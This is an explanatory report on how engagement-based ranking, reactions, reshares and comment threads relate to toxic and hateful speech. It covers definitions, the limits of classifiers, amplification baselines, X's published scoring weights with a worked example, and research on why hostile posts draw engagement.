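# How engagement-based ranking, reactions, reshares and comment threads shape the spread of toxic and hateful speech

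## What counts as toxic or hateful speech, and what is a platform affordance?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) choose the order in which people see one another's posts. Twitter originally showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) recounts that the company began ranking posts by predicted relevance in 2016, which moved older posts up and added some from accounts the user did not follow. Large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts largely by the predicted probability that a viewer will like, reply to, share, click or dwell on each one. The buttons under a post supply the data for those predictions, and several also spread the post to new readers.

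Critics of this arrangement argue that it gives rude and hateful posts an advantage over calmer ones. Others put more of the blame on users who seek such posts out, or on platforms that fail to remove them. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Studies in this field often use the same tool to measure rudeness, contempt for a rival party and hatred of minorities, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

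### Rudeness, hostility and hatred

*Beyond Incivility* (Rossini, 2022) distinguishes incivility, which is a matter of tone, from intolerance, which is a matter of substance. Suppose a resident writes in an online argument about new flats, "This plan is bloody stupid and so is whoever drew it." The comment is uncivil, but the objection to the plan would remain without the swearing and the insult. If another resident politely writes, "Tenants should have no say in how this town is run," the comment is intolerant because it would shut a group of people out of public life, however it was worded.

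In her scheme, hate speech is a subtype of intolerance, as in "Immigrants are vermin, keep them out of our street." The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* similarly defines it as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. This includes images, memes and gestures, but not attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders or articles of faith. The definition therefore covers a post that calls a religion's believers subhuman but not one that mocks their doctrine. It has no legal force and is broader than incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. International human rights law prohibits such incitement but has no agreed definition of hate speech.

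Out-group hostility is aimed at a group the speaker does not belong to, very often a political one: "People who vote for that party don't care about children." Whether such a post is also hate speech depends on which groups the definition protects. The United Nations does not include political allegiance among the characteristics it names. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of posts from a single day on Twitter, does count political groups as possible targets, and its examples of hateful posts include one that calls Greens vermin. Political targets made up as much as 66% of the hate speech it found in German. Under a definition that excludes political groups, those posts would count as out-group hostility but not as hate speech.

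Toxic speech is the most loosely defined of these terms and the one researchers measure most. The usual definition comes from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. "Shut up, you clown, nobody asked you" is toxic by this definition, even though it doesn't attack a group.

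Rossini found that incivility and intolerance overlapped only partly in 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, some posted on Facebook and some on the news sites themselves. Two coders marked 37.8% of the comments as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil in tone. A tool that flagged comments only for uncivil tone would therefore have missed about half of the intolerant comments in this sample, and roughly nine in ten of the comments it flagged would have been rude but not intolerant.

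### How researchers measure it

Nobody can read millions of posts by hand, so most large studies use a classifier, a program that learns from human-labelled examples and then scores new text. The most common is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with separate scores for insults, threats, "identity attacks" and other categories. The researcher picks a cut-off, such as 0.7, and counts any text that scores above it as toxic.

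In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or examine the tool and found many problems with this practice. A score of 0.7 does not mean that a post is 70% toxic or that 70% of readers would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial collection in which half the texts were toxic, which no real platform resembles. The program scores the text alone, without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored the same standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

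The toxicity label can also fail to match what a study is about. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 score against human judgements of political incivility was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Some papers in the review still used the toxicity score to study incivility or hate speech without mentioning the mismatch. Their results will soon be harder to check because Perspective's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

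Human coding is slower but usually measures the concept more closely. For *HateDay*, 36 annotators labelled 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from 21 September 2022 as hateful, offensive or neutral, with three annotators per tweet. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, partly because many were plainly harmless. Hateful tweets averaged 0.7% of the total. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language.

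But annotators' judgements vary with the instructions they receive and the beliefs they hold. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the answers were yes. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Research from 2022, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate insults against Black people as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

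Large language models are the newest tool for identifying hateful speech. A researcher gives the model a definition and a post and asks whether the post fits the definition, often with reasons. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases. All four scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases labeled hateful and the share of harmless cases labeled harmless.

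Because hate speech is rare, even a detector with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Take 100,000 posts of which 700 are hateful, the average rate in *HateDay*. A model that catches 95% of the hateful posts and passes 95% of the rest will flag 665 posts correctly and 4,965 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in eight is right. Tonneau and colleagues found that older tools also performed much worse on random tweets than on the HateCheck test. The tools' average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks hateful posts above others at every possible cut-off, averaged 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the random tweets. Much of what the detectors ranked highest was offensive but not hateful.

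### Two kinds of error

Classifiers often miss implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and includes stereotypes, irony, code words and jokes at a group's expense. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 on four collections of labelled text. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in a collection of explicit comments and 75.4% in ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate. Amazon's service missed 8.1% and 51.9% respectively. The ToxiGen results need some caution because the collection is partly machine-written, but Perspective also missed 55% of the hateful texts in a collection of implicit hate drawn from real posts.

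The opposite error is to flag harmless speech because of who is talking or which words they use. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets and tested it on tweets that human annotators had not found offensive. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. At that time, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

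Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt, cause a similar problem. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built test posts from real tweets by non-binary users and asked six transgender and non-binary annotators to judge each post twice. The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful when they were told to assume the writer was a member of the group, and 82.4% when they were told to assume the writer was an outsider. The text was identical, so a program that sees only the text cannot get both right. Even when the wording made clear that the writer was a member of the group, the annotators considered only about 5% of the posts flagged by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to be harmful.

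Newer models have narrowed these gaps without closing them. Wang and Song found that false alarms in their 2026 models were still concentrated on reclaimed slurs. Two of the four models also missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and tended to describe them as personal dislike. A definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic made no difference. HateCheck is also an easy test here because, as Hartmann and colleagues noted in their 2025 audit, it does not cover implicit hate speech or dialect.

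### Features and affordances

A platform feature is a technical element, such as a like button or a reply box. An affordance is a possibility for action that arises when people use a feature. *Social media platforms and the spreading of hate speech* (Clausen, Frischlich and Mayer, 2026) illustrates the difference with Twitter's account names. The freedom to pick any username is a feature, and the anonymity it can give the user is an affordance. Someone who signs up under their full legal name doesn't get anonymity from the same feature. Anonymity can protect a gay teenager in a hostile town, but it can also protect the person who harasses him.

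Four affordances come up repeatedly in research on hatred and radicalisation:

- Anonymity lets people separate what they do online from who they are offline, which can loosen their restraint.
- Visibility concerns how far a post reaches, through sharing for instance, and how present a person or group is on the platform. Members of minorities who speak up there gain an audience and may draw attacks.
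- Collectivity is the possibility of forming groups, whose norms can make hatred seem acceptable and whose members can coordinate.
- Interactivity is the possibility of exchange, through comments and shares, and it builds on the other three.

The list of affordances is a matter of convention. Kakavand's *Far-right social media communication in the light of technology affordances* uses six others, including persistence (posts stay available) and searchability.

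An affordance makes an action easier, but whether people take that action depends on many other things. In Rossini's study of Brazilian online comments, Facebook users appeared under their real names, while the news sites allowed pseudonyms. If anonymity were the only influence, the news sites would have had more abuse. But after she controlled for topic and the course of the discussion, incivility did not differ significantly between the platforms, and intolerant comments were about 43% more likely on Facebook. She had expected more intolerance on Facebook because the news sites systematically moderated their comments and nobody did so on the Facebook page.

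### Amplification, and compared with what?

People often say that a platform "amplifies" hate, and they mean several things by it. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, list three common readings: that a ranking shows the content more than some other ranking would, that the platform distributes it at all, or that users had no say in seeing it. Only the comparison with another ranking yields a number for what the ranking itself contributes. In that sense, amplification is how much more often content appears under a ranking than under a stated baseline feed:

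amplification = (rate in the ranked feed ÷ rate in the baseline feed) − 1

Zero means that the two feeds show the content equally often, and a negative value means that ranking makes it appear less often. The result depends heavily on the baseline. For example, a user's ranked feed might contain 6 toxic posts in every 100.

| Baseline feed | Toxic posts per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological: followed accounts, newest first | 4 | +50% |
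| Random: drawn from all posts on the platform that day | 8 | −25% |
| Chosen: the posts this user would have picked | 3 | +100% |

The feed is the same in all three rows. It amplifies toxic posts relative to the chronological list, suppresses them relative to the random draw, and doubles them relative to what the user would choose. None of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often and leaves out accounts the user doesn't follow. A random feed would be full of posts in languages the user cannot read. People perhaps care most about the comparison with the user's own choice, but that choice is the hardest baseline to observe. In *The Myth of the Algorithm*, Lum and Lazovich object to definitions of amplification that assume a neutral baseline, because none exists.

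The chronological feed is the usual baseline for measuring amplification, since platforms have often offered one. Huszár and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a randomly assigned control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that kept the old chronological feed. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) instead uses the rate at which matching videos appeared before personalisation set in. Studies also differ in how they calculate amplification. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) subtracted the number of an author's tweets in the chronological timelines from the number in the ranked ones. An author who goes from 50 tweets to 60 gains more on that measure than one who goes from 1 to 2, although the second author's proportional increase is larger.

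Classifier errors can distort these figures. If a classifier misses the same share of hateful posts in both feeds, the ratio between the feeds stays the same. False alarms can change the ratio even when they are equally common in both feeds. Suppose the ranked feed truly contains 2 hateful posts per 100 and the baseline contains 1, an amplification of 100%. If the classifier also wrongly flags 5 harmless posts per 100 in each feed, the study will count 7 against 6 and report an amplification of 17%. And if a ranking favours hateful jokes over open slurs, a study whose classifier misses the jokes may find no amplification at all.

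## How does an engagement-ranked feed decide what to show?

A platform with an engagement-ranked feed gathers posts the viewer might see, predicts how the viewer would react to each, combines the predictions into a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts that its rules allow. Large platforms work in broadly the same way, though Facebook has also given its emoji reactions their own weights. Outsiders can follow the process in most detail on X, which has published much of the code for its default feed, For You.

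X first released ranking code in March 2023. It released a rebuilt system in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). On 13 August 2026 it added the numbers that set how much each predicted reaction counts, according to Antipov's Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

### Gathering the posts

The candidates come from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in an overview of its code. A system called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Another, called Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. Phoenix turns the viewer's features and engagement history into a list of numbers and does the same for every post. It then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. (The measure of a match is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.)

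The engagement history consists of what the viewer liked, replied to, shared and so on. Someone who has spent a week arguing under posts about asylum seekers has a history full of those posts, so Phoenix is likely to retrieve more like them. This retrieval step, which a chronological feed lacks, can change how much hostile content a person sees even before posts are scored.

X then discards duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. It also drops old posts. Antipov puts the age limit at 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the August code, found that the limit depends on where a post came from. A few thousand candidates remain to be scored.

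### Predicting what the viewer will do

Phoenix also predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of many actions on a candidate post. It does this with a neural network derived from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, which takes the viewer's history and the post as input. X's overview from May 2026 lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting (X's word for resharing), quoting, marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about sixty predictions in the August code, some of them estimates of quantities such as viewing time.

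The network scores each post independently of the others in the batch. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb from the system. If that is right, angry posts can do well without an engineer writing a rule that favours them. When people with similar histories often reply to such posts, the network can learn that from the record and predict a high chance of a reply.

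### Turning predictions into a score

X multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Actions that X wants to encourage have positive weights, and signs of displeasure have negative ones. The weights have changed several times:

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
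| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – | – |
| Quote | – | 5 | – |
| Share by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Share by copied link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

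A dash marks an action with no reported weight. In 2023 a single negative feedback signal covered "not interested", muting and blocking, so the −74 in those three rows is one shared weight.

The 2023 figures for likes and replies appear in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, and those for negative feedback and reports in a guide by PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools. These figures were not entirely stable. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, cited an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 reposts, twice the later figure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* mentions that the file was edited soon after its release, which may explain the difference.

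The August 2026 figures are better supported than the December ones. Antipov and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* both took them from the published code and agree, and Social Media Today reported the same values for replies, quotes and shares, citing a Business Insider reporter. The December figures come from one person's reading. Mick tracks each release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* with the help of an AI model. He found that the penalty for "not interested" had grown in four steps since August, while the penalties for muting, blocking and reporting had not changed.

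The size of a weight does not show how much an action affects scores, because some actions are far rarer than others. According to a comment that X added to its code, a like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report. The average like term therefore adds more than twice as much to a score as the average report term takes away, even though the report weight is 468 times as large. Reports matter when the predicted chance of a report is unusually high.

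### A worked example

Suppose a viewer follows two accounts. One posts a photograph of a restored village bridge. The other writes, "Anyone who votes for that party is too stupid to raise children." The second post is toxic and expresses out-group hostility, but it is not hate speech under the United Nations definition. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are those of August 2026. Each cell gives the probability, followed by the amount it adds to or subtracts from the score.

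| Predicted action | Bridge post | Hostile post | Hostile post, viewer likelier to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 → +0.050 | 0.05 → +0.025 | 0.05 → +0.025 |
| Reply | 0.01 → +0.050 | 0.06 → +0.300 | 0.06 → +0.300 |
| Quote | 0 → 0 | 0.01 → +0.050 | 0.01 → +0.050 |
| Repost | 0.01 → +0.010 | 0.01 → +0.010 | 0.01 → +0.010 |
| "Not interested" | 0.001 → −0.043 | 0.003 → −0.130 | 0.003 → −0.130 |
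| Report | 0.0001 → −0.023 | 0.0005 → −0.117 | 0.003 → −0.702 |
| **Score** | **about 0.04** | **about 0.14** | **about −0.45** |

The viewer is half as likely to like the hostile post as the bridge post, three times as likely to mark it "not interested" and five times as likely to report it. The hostile post still scores about three times as high because it is more likely to get a reply. If its chance of a reply were 0.01, as it is for the bridge post, it would score −0.11.

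The formula has one term for replies, so a viewer who is likely to write "You're a disgrace" gives a post the same boost as one who is equally likely to write "Well said". Anger can still lower a post's score if it also raises the predicted chance of a mute, a block or a report. But many people who are annoyed enough to argue do not press any of those buttons, and their replies count in the post's favour. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, and wrote that X had since given extra weight to predicted replies to friends' posts.

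The weights affect the size of the hostile post's advantage. Under the 2023 weights, leaving out quotes and replies that the author answers, the bridge post would score about 0.08 and the hostile post about 0.44, a ratio of more than five to one. With the December 2026 weights for likes and "not interested", and the rest unchanged, the scores would be about 0.05 and 0.11. These comparisons hold the probabilities fixed, although X has also replaced the model that produces them. Still, they show that a platform can shrink the advantage by changing a few weights, without identifying hostile posts.

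The last column of the table shows the same post's score for a different viewer, whose history suggests a 0.3% chance of reporting it. That score is negative. With the other probabilities fixed, the score falls below zero once the predicted chance of a report passes about 0.11%, or roughly one in 900. Because the penalty depends on the viewer, the post can stay out of the feeds of people likely to report it while reaching people likely to applaud it or argue with it.

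In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their own feeds by marking what they don't want to see. That benefit goes to people who use the feedback buttons, so a member of an insulted group who habitually argues back could end up seeing more insults than one who habitually reports them. The weighting may also make moderation harder, because moderators will receive fewer reports if hateful posts mostly reach people who are unlikely to report them.

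An audit that uses a few test accounts could find little hostile content in a feed that shows plenty of it to other people, because the accounts' behaviour affects what they receive.

### Does one report cancel hundreds of likes?

On 14 August, X added an explanation to the code to correct a mistaken belief about how much a report hurts a post. Soon after the August release, users had divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. Malk told readers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post." PostEverywhere's guide makes a similar mistake using the 2023 weights.

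The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. Raising a viewer's predicted chance of reporting a post by 0.1 percentage points lowers its score for that viewer as much as cutting the predicted chance of a like by about 47 percentage points. X does not subtract 234 points when someone reports a post that has 468 likes.

Actual reports still have some influence, because the system learns from what people do. According to the comments in X's code, as Antipov summarises them, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts towards ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. Reports from a hundred people who opened the post through a link in a group chat should therefore not have the same effect on ranking as reports from people who found it while scrolling.

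So a group cannot rely on mass reporting to sink a post through the ranking formula, whether it wants to silence somebody or is reporting hateful posts. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still affect other systems, such as moderation, and X can remove or restrict a post outside the formula.

### Adjustments after the sum

X changes the scores in several ways before it picks the posts. It squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps those posts in order but puts them below every post with a non-negative score. In the example, the formula ranks the hostile post last for the viewer with the higher chance of reporting it, but does not remove it. That viewer would probably still never see the post, because the feed has only a few dozen places for thousands of candidates.

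Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. If the hostile post in the example came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.14 to about 0.10, still more than twice the bridge post's score.

Another adjustment stops one account from filling the feed. An author's top post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%. This adds variety but does little to limit an account that posts hostile messages all day. If a followed account wrote four posts that each scored 0.14, all four would still outrank the bridge.

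X also gives small accounts some help. In August, one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers could move up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place if it had fewer than 1,000 views. By December, Mick reports, accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers were eligible, but X tried their posts only on people who could read the language they were written in. A final step reduces the number of near-identical posts in the selection, which somewhat lowers its total score.

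Several newer measures deal more directly with posts that provoke people. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. If the hostile post in the example carried that label, its score would fall by 0.30 to −0.16. It is unclear whether the label would cover a post that provokes hundreds of angry replies without asking for any. Mick also could not confirm that the measure was active, because the last switch that controls it is not in the public code.

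He also found an unused setting that X calls "negativity". It would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they drew more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or an unusual number of link clicks. This is a crude test of negativity, because an appeal for help after a flood might also get many reposts and few likes.

### Filters and labels

After ranking, X selects 50 posts and checks whether it may show each one. It usually displays 35, and the spares replace any that fail. This check, which X calls visibility filtering, uses safety labels, not engagement predictions. Depending on the result, X shows the post, hides it behind a warning that the viewer can tap through, or drops it.

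The labels cover spam, malicious links, abuse, incitement to hatred and violent speech. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted 26 checks that apply only to these posts. X can therefore leave a post out of its recommendations to strangers and still show it to the author's followers. According to Mick, it does this with posts labelled as insults aimed at people, which do not reach non-followers' For You feeds.

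This lets X limit abuse that draws a lot of engagement, because the filter can drop a post however high its score. But it only works on posts that get a label. If a classifier detects slurs but misses coded contempt, the coded post keeps its full score, including the part that comes from replies. An account with a large following can also reach many people with posts that X would not recommend to people who don't follow it. The scoring formula matters more for those posts because fewer of the safety rules apply to them.

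Advertising can also change the order of posts. X separates ranked posts that are safe for brands from those that are not, then rearranges them so that ads appear next to the safe ones. This keeps ads away from hostile posts but does not remove those posts from the feed.

### What X has not published

The word "weights" causes some confusion about how open X has been. The company has published the weights in its scoring formula, such as 5 for a reply, but not the weights inside the live neural network, the very large set of learned numbers that produces the probabilities. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch interview in which Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that people outside the company can run parts of the system themselves. They can do so with small models or artificial data, but they cannot find out what probability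 of a reply the live system would give a particular hostile post for a particular viewer.

Other omissions affect hate speech more directly. According to the anonymous guide *What's missing* (2026), X left out some rule files and the instructions it gives Grox, its content-labelling system. X also put the placeholder 9.99 in place of several cut-offs that decide when a label applies. Without the instructions and cut-offs, outsiders can see that a label for hateful content exists but not how bad a post must be to get it. The method for building a viewer's engagement history and the system that auctions advertisements are also missing.

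X has begun to let some users download a summary of the labels it applied to their account and posts over the past month. The summary could help people who suspect that X has limited their reach, but it contains no information about the posts that X shows them.

Outsiders also cannot tell from the code alone whether the live feed runs on it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July 2026 to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check it against the running system. The August release included much more than the one in 2023, but not everything Musk had promised. The published formula shows how hostile posts could gain an advantage, but researchers have to record what real feeds contain to learn how often they do.

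## Why does hostile content draw engagement?

Engagement-based ranking gives hostile posts an advantage only if people tend to react to them. Psychologists have several explanations for this tendency. One is that negative events hold people's attention more strongly than positive ones. Another is group loyalty, because sharing an attack on a rival party shows people's friends which side they are on. Most of the early evidence came from counting words in posts and checking how often people shared those posts. More recently, researchers have hidden toxic posts from people's feeds to see how their behaviour changes.

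### Moral and emotional words

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used word lists to count moral words, emotional words and words that are both, such as "hate", and compared the counts with the number of retweets (Twitter's name for reshares). Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change. For gun control and climate change, the association was stronger among people who shared the politics of the tweet's author.

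These figures cover moral emotion in general, not only hostility. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, positive moral-emotional words were associated with 92% more retweets and negative ones with 13% fewer. In the tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with 31% more retweets, and positive ones had no clear association.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results with the original data. But when they tested six other sets of tweets, on subjects from Brexit to COVID-19, they found that moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two. In the COVID-19 set, the link disappeared once they controlled for the same factors as the original study, such as how many followers the tweet's author had.

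They then tested a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. A higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six sets. Taken alone, it was a better predictor than the count of moral-emotional words in five of the six, perhaps because longer tweets contain more of every letter. People don't share tweets because of these letters, so a correlation in a very large set of tweets is weak evidence of what makes people share.

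Members of the original team responded with a larger, preregistered study that repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found that each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. It also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found a 12% increase per word, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 19%. The link seems to exist on average, but it is smaller than the 2017 estimate and varies with the subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional wording spread widely when people blamed an individual, but that the effect weakened or even reversed when they discussed structural problems of governance.

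Brady and Van Bavel (2025) used experiments to test whether moral-emotional wording causes sharing, which pooled correlations cannot show. The results indicated that such wording does make people more willing to share a message. They also pointed to a possible motive, since partisans who shared these messages seemed more committed to people on their own side. However, those partisans also came across as less open-minded and less worth talking to across party lines.

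### Mentions of the other side

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. To determine whom each post was about, they counted politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" or "far-right". A Republican's mention of a Democrat counted as an out-group word, and a mention of a fellow Republican as an in-group word.

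Each out-group word was associated with 67% more shares on average (41% for news outlets and 99% for politicians). Each negative word was associated with 14% more shares and each moral-emotional word with 10% more, while in-group words had no clear association with shares. On Facebook, each out-group word was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions.

But a mention is not necessarily an attack. One of the most shared posts in the sample announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. Share counts also depend on how many people see a post, which the platform's ranking partly determines. Rathje and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how much the algorithms had contributed. The 67% therefore reflects both people's preferences and any extra reach the ranking gave these posts.

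Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, measured hostility more directly. They used the language model GPT-4o to label 62,118 Facebook posts from July 2024 for out-group hostility and for solidarity with the poster's own side. The posts came from 484 accounts of American politicians, commentators and partisan media. During that month a gunman shot Trump, then a presidential candidate, and President Joe Biden ended his campaign for re-election. The table shows how much more engagement a post received if it expressed hostility or solidarity.

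| Accounts and period | Out-group hostility | In-group solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, before the shooting | +43% | +36% |
| Conservative, after the shooting | +20% | +53% |
| Conservative, after Biden withdrew | +51% | +26% |
| Liberal, before the shooting | +46% | +20% |
| Liberal, after the shooting | +55% | no clear difference |
| Liberal, after Biden withdrew | +79% | +91% |

Hostility was usually the better predictor of engagement, but solidarity became the better predictor on each side when that side was in trouble. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Ukraine, based on posts by pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian news sources. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, each mention of the other side was associated with 4% to 23% more engagement, a much weaker link than in the United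 States. After the invasion, posts by pro-Ukrainian sources that expressed solidarity with Ukrainians were more strongly associated with engagement than posts that attacked Russians.

People therefore seem to respond to posts that matter to their group. Hostility is only one way to write such a post, but it is effective in ordinary American politics.

### An experiment that hid toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how hiding toxic text affects what people do on social media. In July 2022 the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension, without mentioning toxicity in the recruitment material. For two weeks the extension only recorded what participants did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid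 toxic text from 391 of them, chosen at random, while the other 351 saw everything as usual.

As a page loaded, the extension sent the text of each post, comment and reply to the researchers' server, where a classifier, usually Detoxify, scored its toxicity from 0 to 1. Detoxify's developers trained it to predict the share of human raters who would call a text toxic, so a score of 0.3 corresponds roughly to three raters in ten. The extension hid everything above 0.3. This typically took about 0.4 seconds on Twitter. Pages load posts ahead of the reader's position, so the extension hid many toxic posts before the participant scrolled to them, and the next post moved up to fill the gap. The extension never hid what participants wrote themselves.

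It removed 6.6% of the content the platforms would have shown and cut the average toxicity score by 73%. Because it worked inside the browser, the platforms received no signal that it was running, and they kept offering both groups equally toxic posts. The table shows the changes in the group with hidden posts, relative to the average for each outcome. "Weak" marks a result significant only at the 10% level, and a dash marks an outcome the researchers did not measure.

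| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −9% | no clear change | −7% |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | – |
| Advertisements shown | −27% | −6% (weak) | – |
| Clicks on advertisements | −19% | −20% | – |
| Reactions, posts and retweets | −10% (weak) | no clear change | increase (weak) |
| Toxicity of participants' own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

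The 9% drop on Facebook amounts to 1.3 minutes a day. Participants spent about as long on Twitter as before but opened it 1.4 fewer times a day. They clicked on the same share of the advertisements they saw, so clicks fell because they saw fewer advertisements. The researchers also counted the few advertisements that the extension removed, so hiding did not directly reduce the number. They estimated that Facebook and Twitter lost about $440 in revenue over the whole experiment.

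The clearest changes were in behaviour that others cannot see. Participants opened fewer comment sections, but on Twitter they reacted, posted and retweeted about as much as before. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people may be willing to read toxic posts but not to like or share them, because others could take that as an endorsement. If so, a ranking based on clicks and viewing time will reflect an interest in toxic posts that a count of likes would not.

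The participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic on Facebook and Twitter. This may be because people copy the tone around them, or because they had fewer insults to answer. In either case, showing people less toxic speech could reduce how much of it they write. Both the drop in toxicity and the drop in engagement were larger among people who had seen more toxic content during the first two weeks.

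The fall in the combined index of engagement was significant only at the 10% level when the researchers calculated the uncertainty more strictly, allowing for the similarity of one person's behaviour from day to day. The results for Facebook engagement and for the toxicity of participants' own posts held up better. Other reasons for caution are that the sample consisted of heavy desktop users, with a higher share of Democrats than American Twitter users generally, and that the extension could not hide anything on their phones.

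The drop in engagement might also have had little to do with toxicity. The platforms had chosen the hidden posts because they expected people to engage with them, so removing any 6.6% of a feed might make it duller. The experiment had no third group with the same number of harmless posts hidden, which would have tested this. In reply, the researchers point to an earlier Facebook experiment in which reducing posts from like-minded sources did not change how long people stayed. They also found that the mix of topics in their participants' feeds hardly changed.

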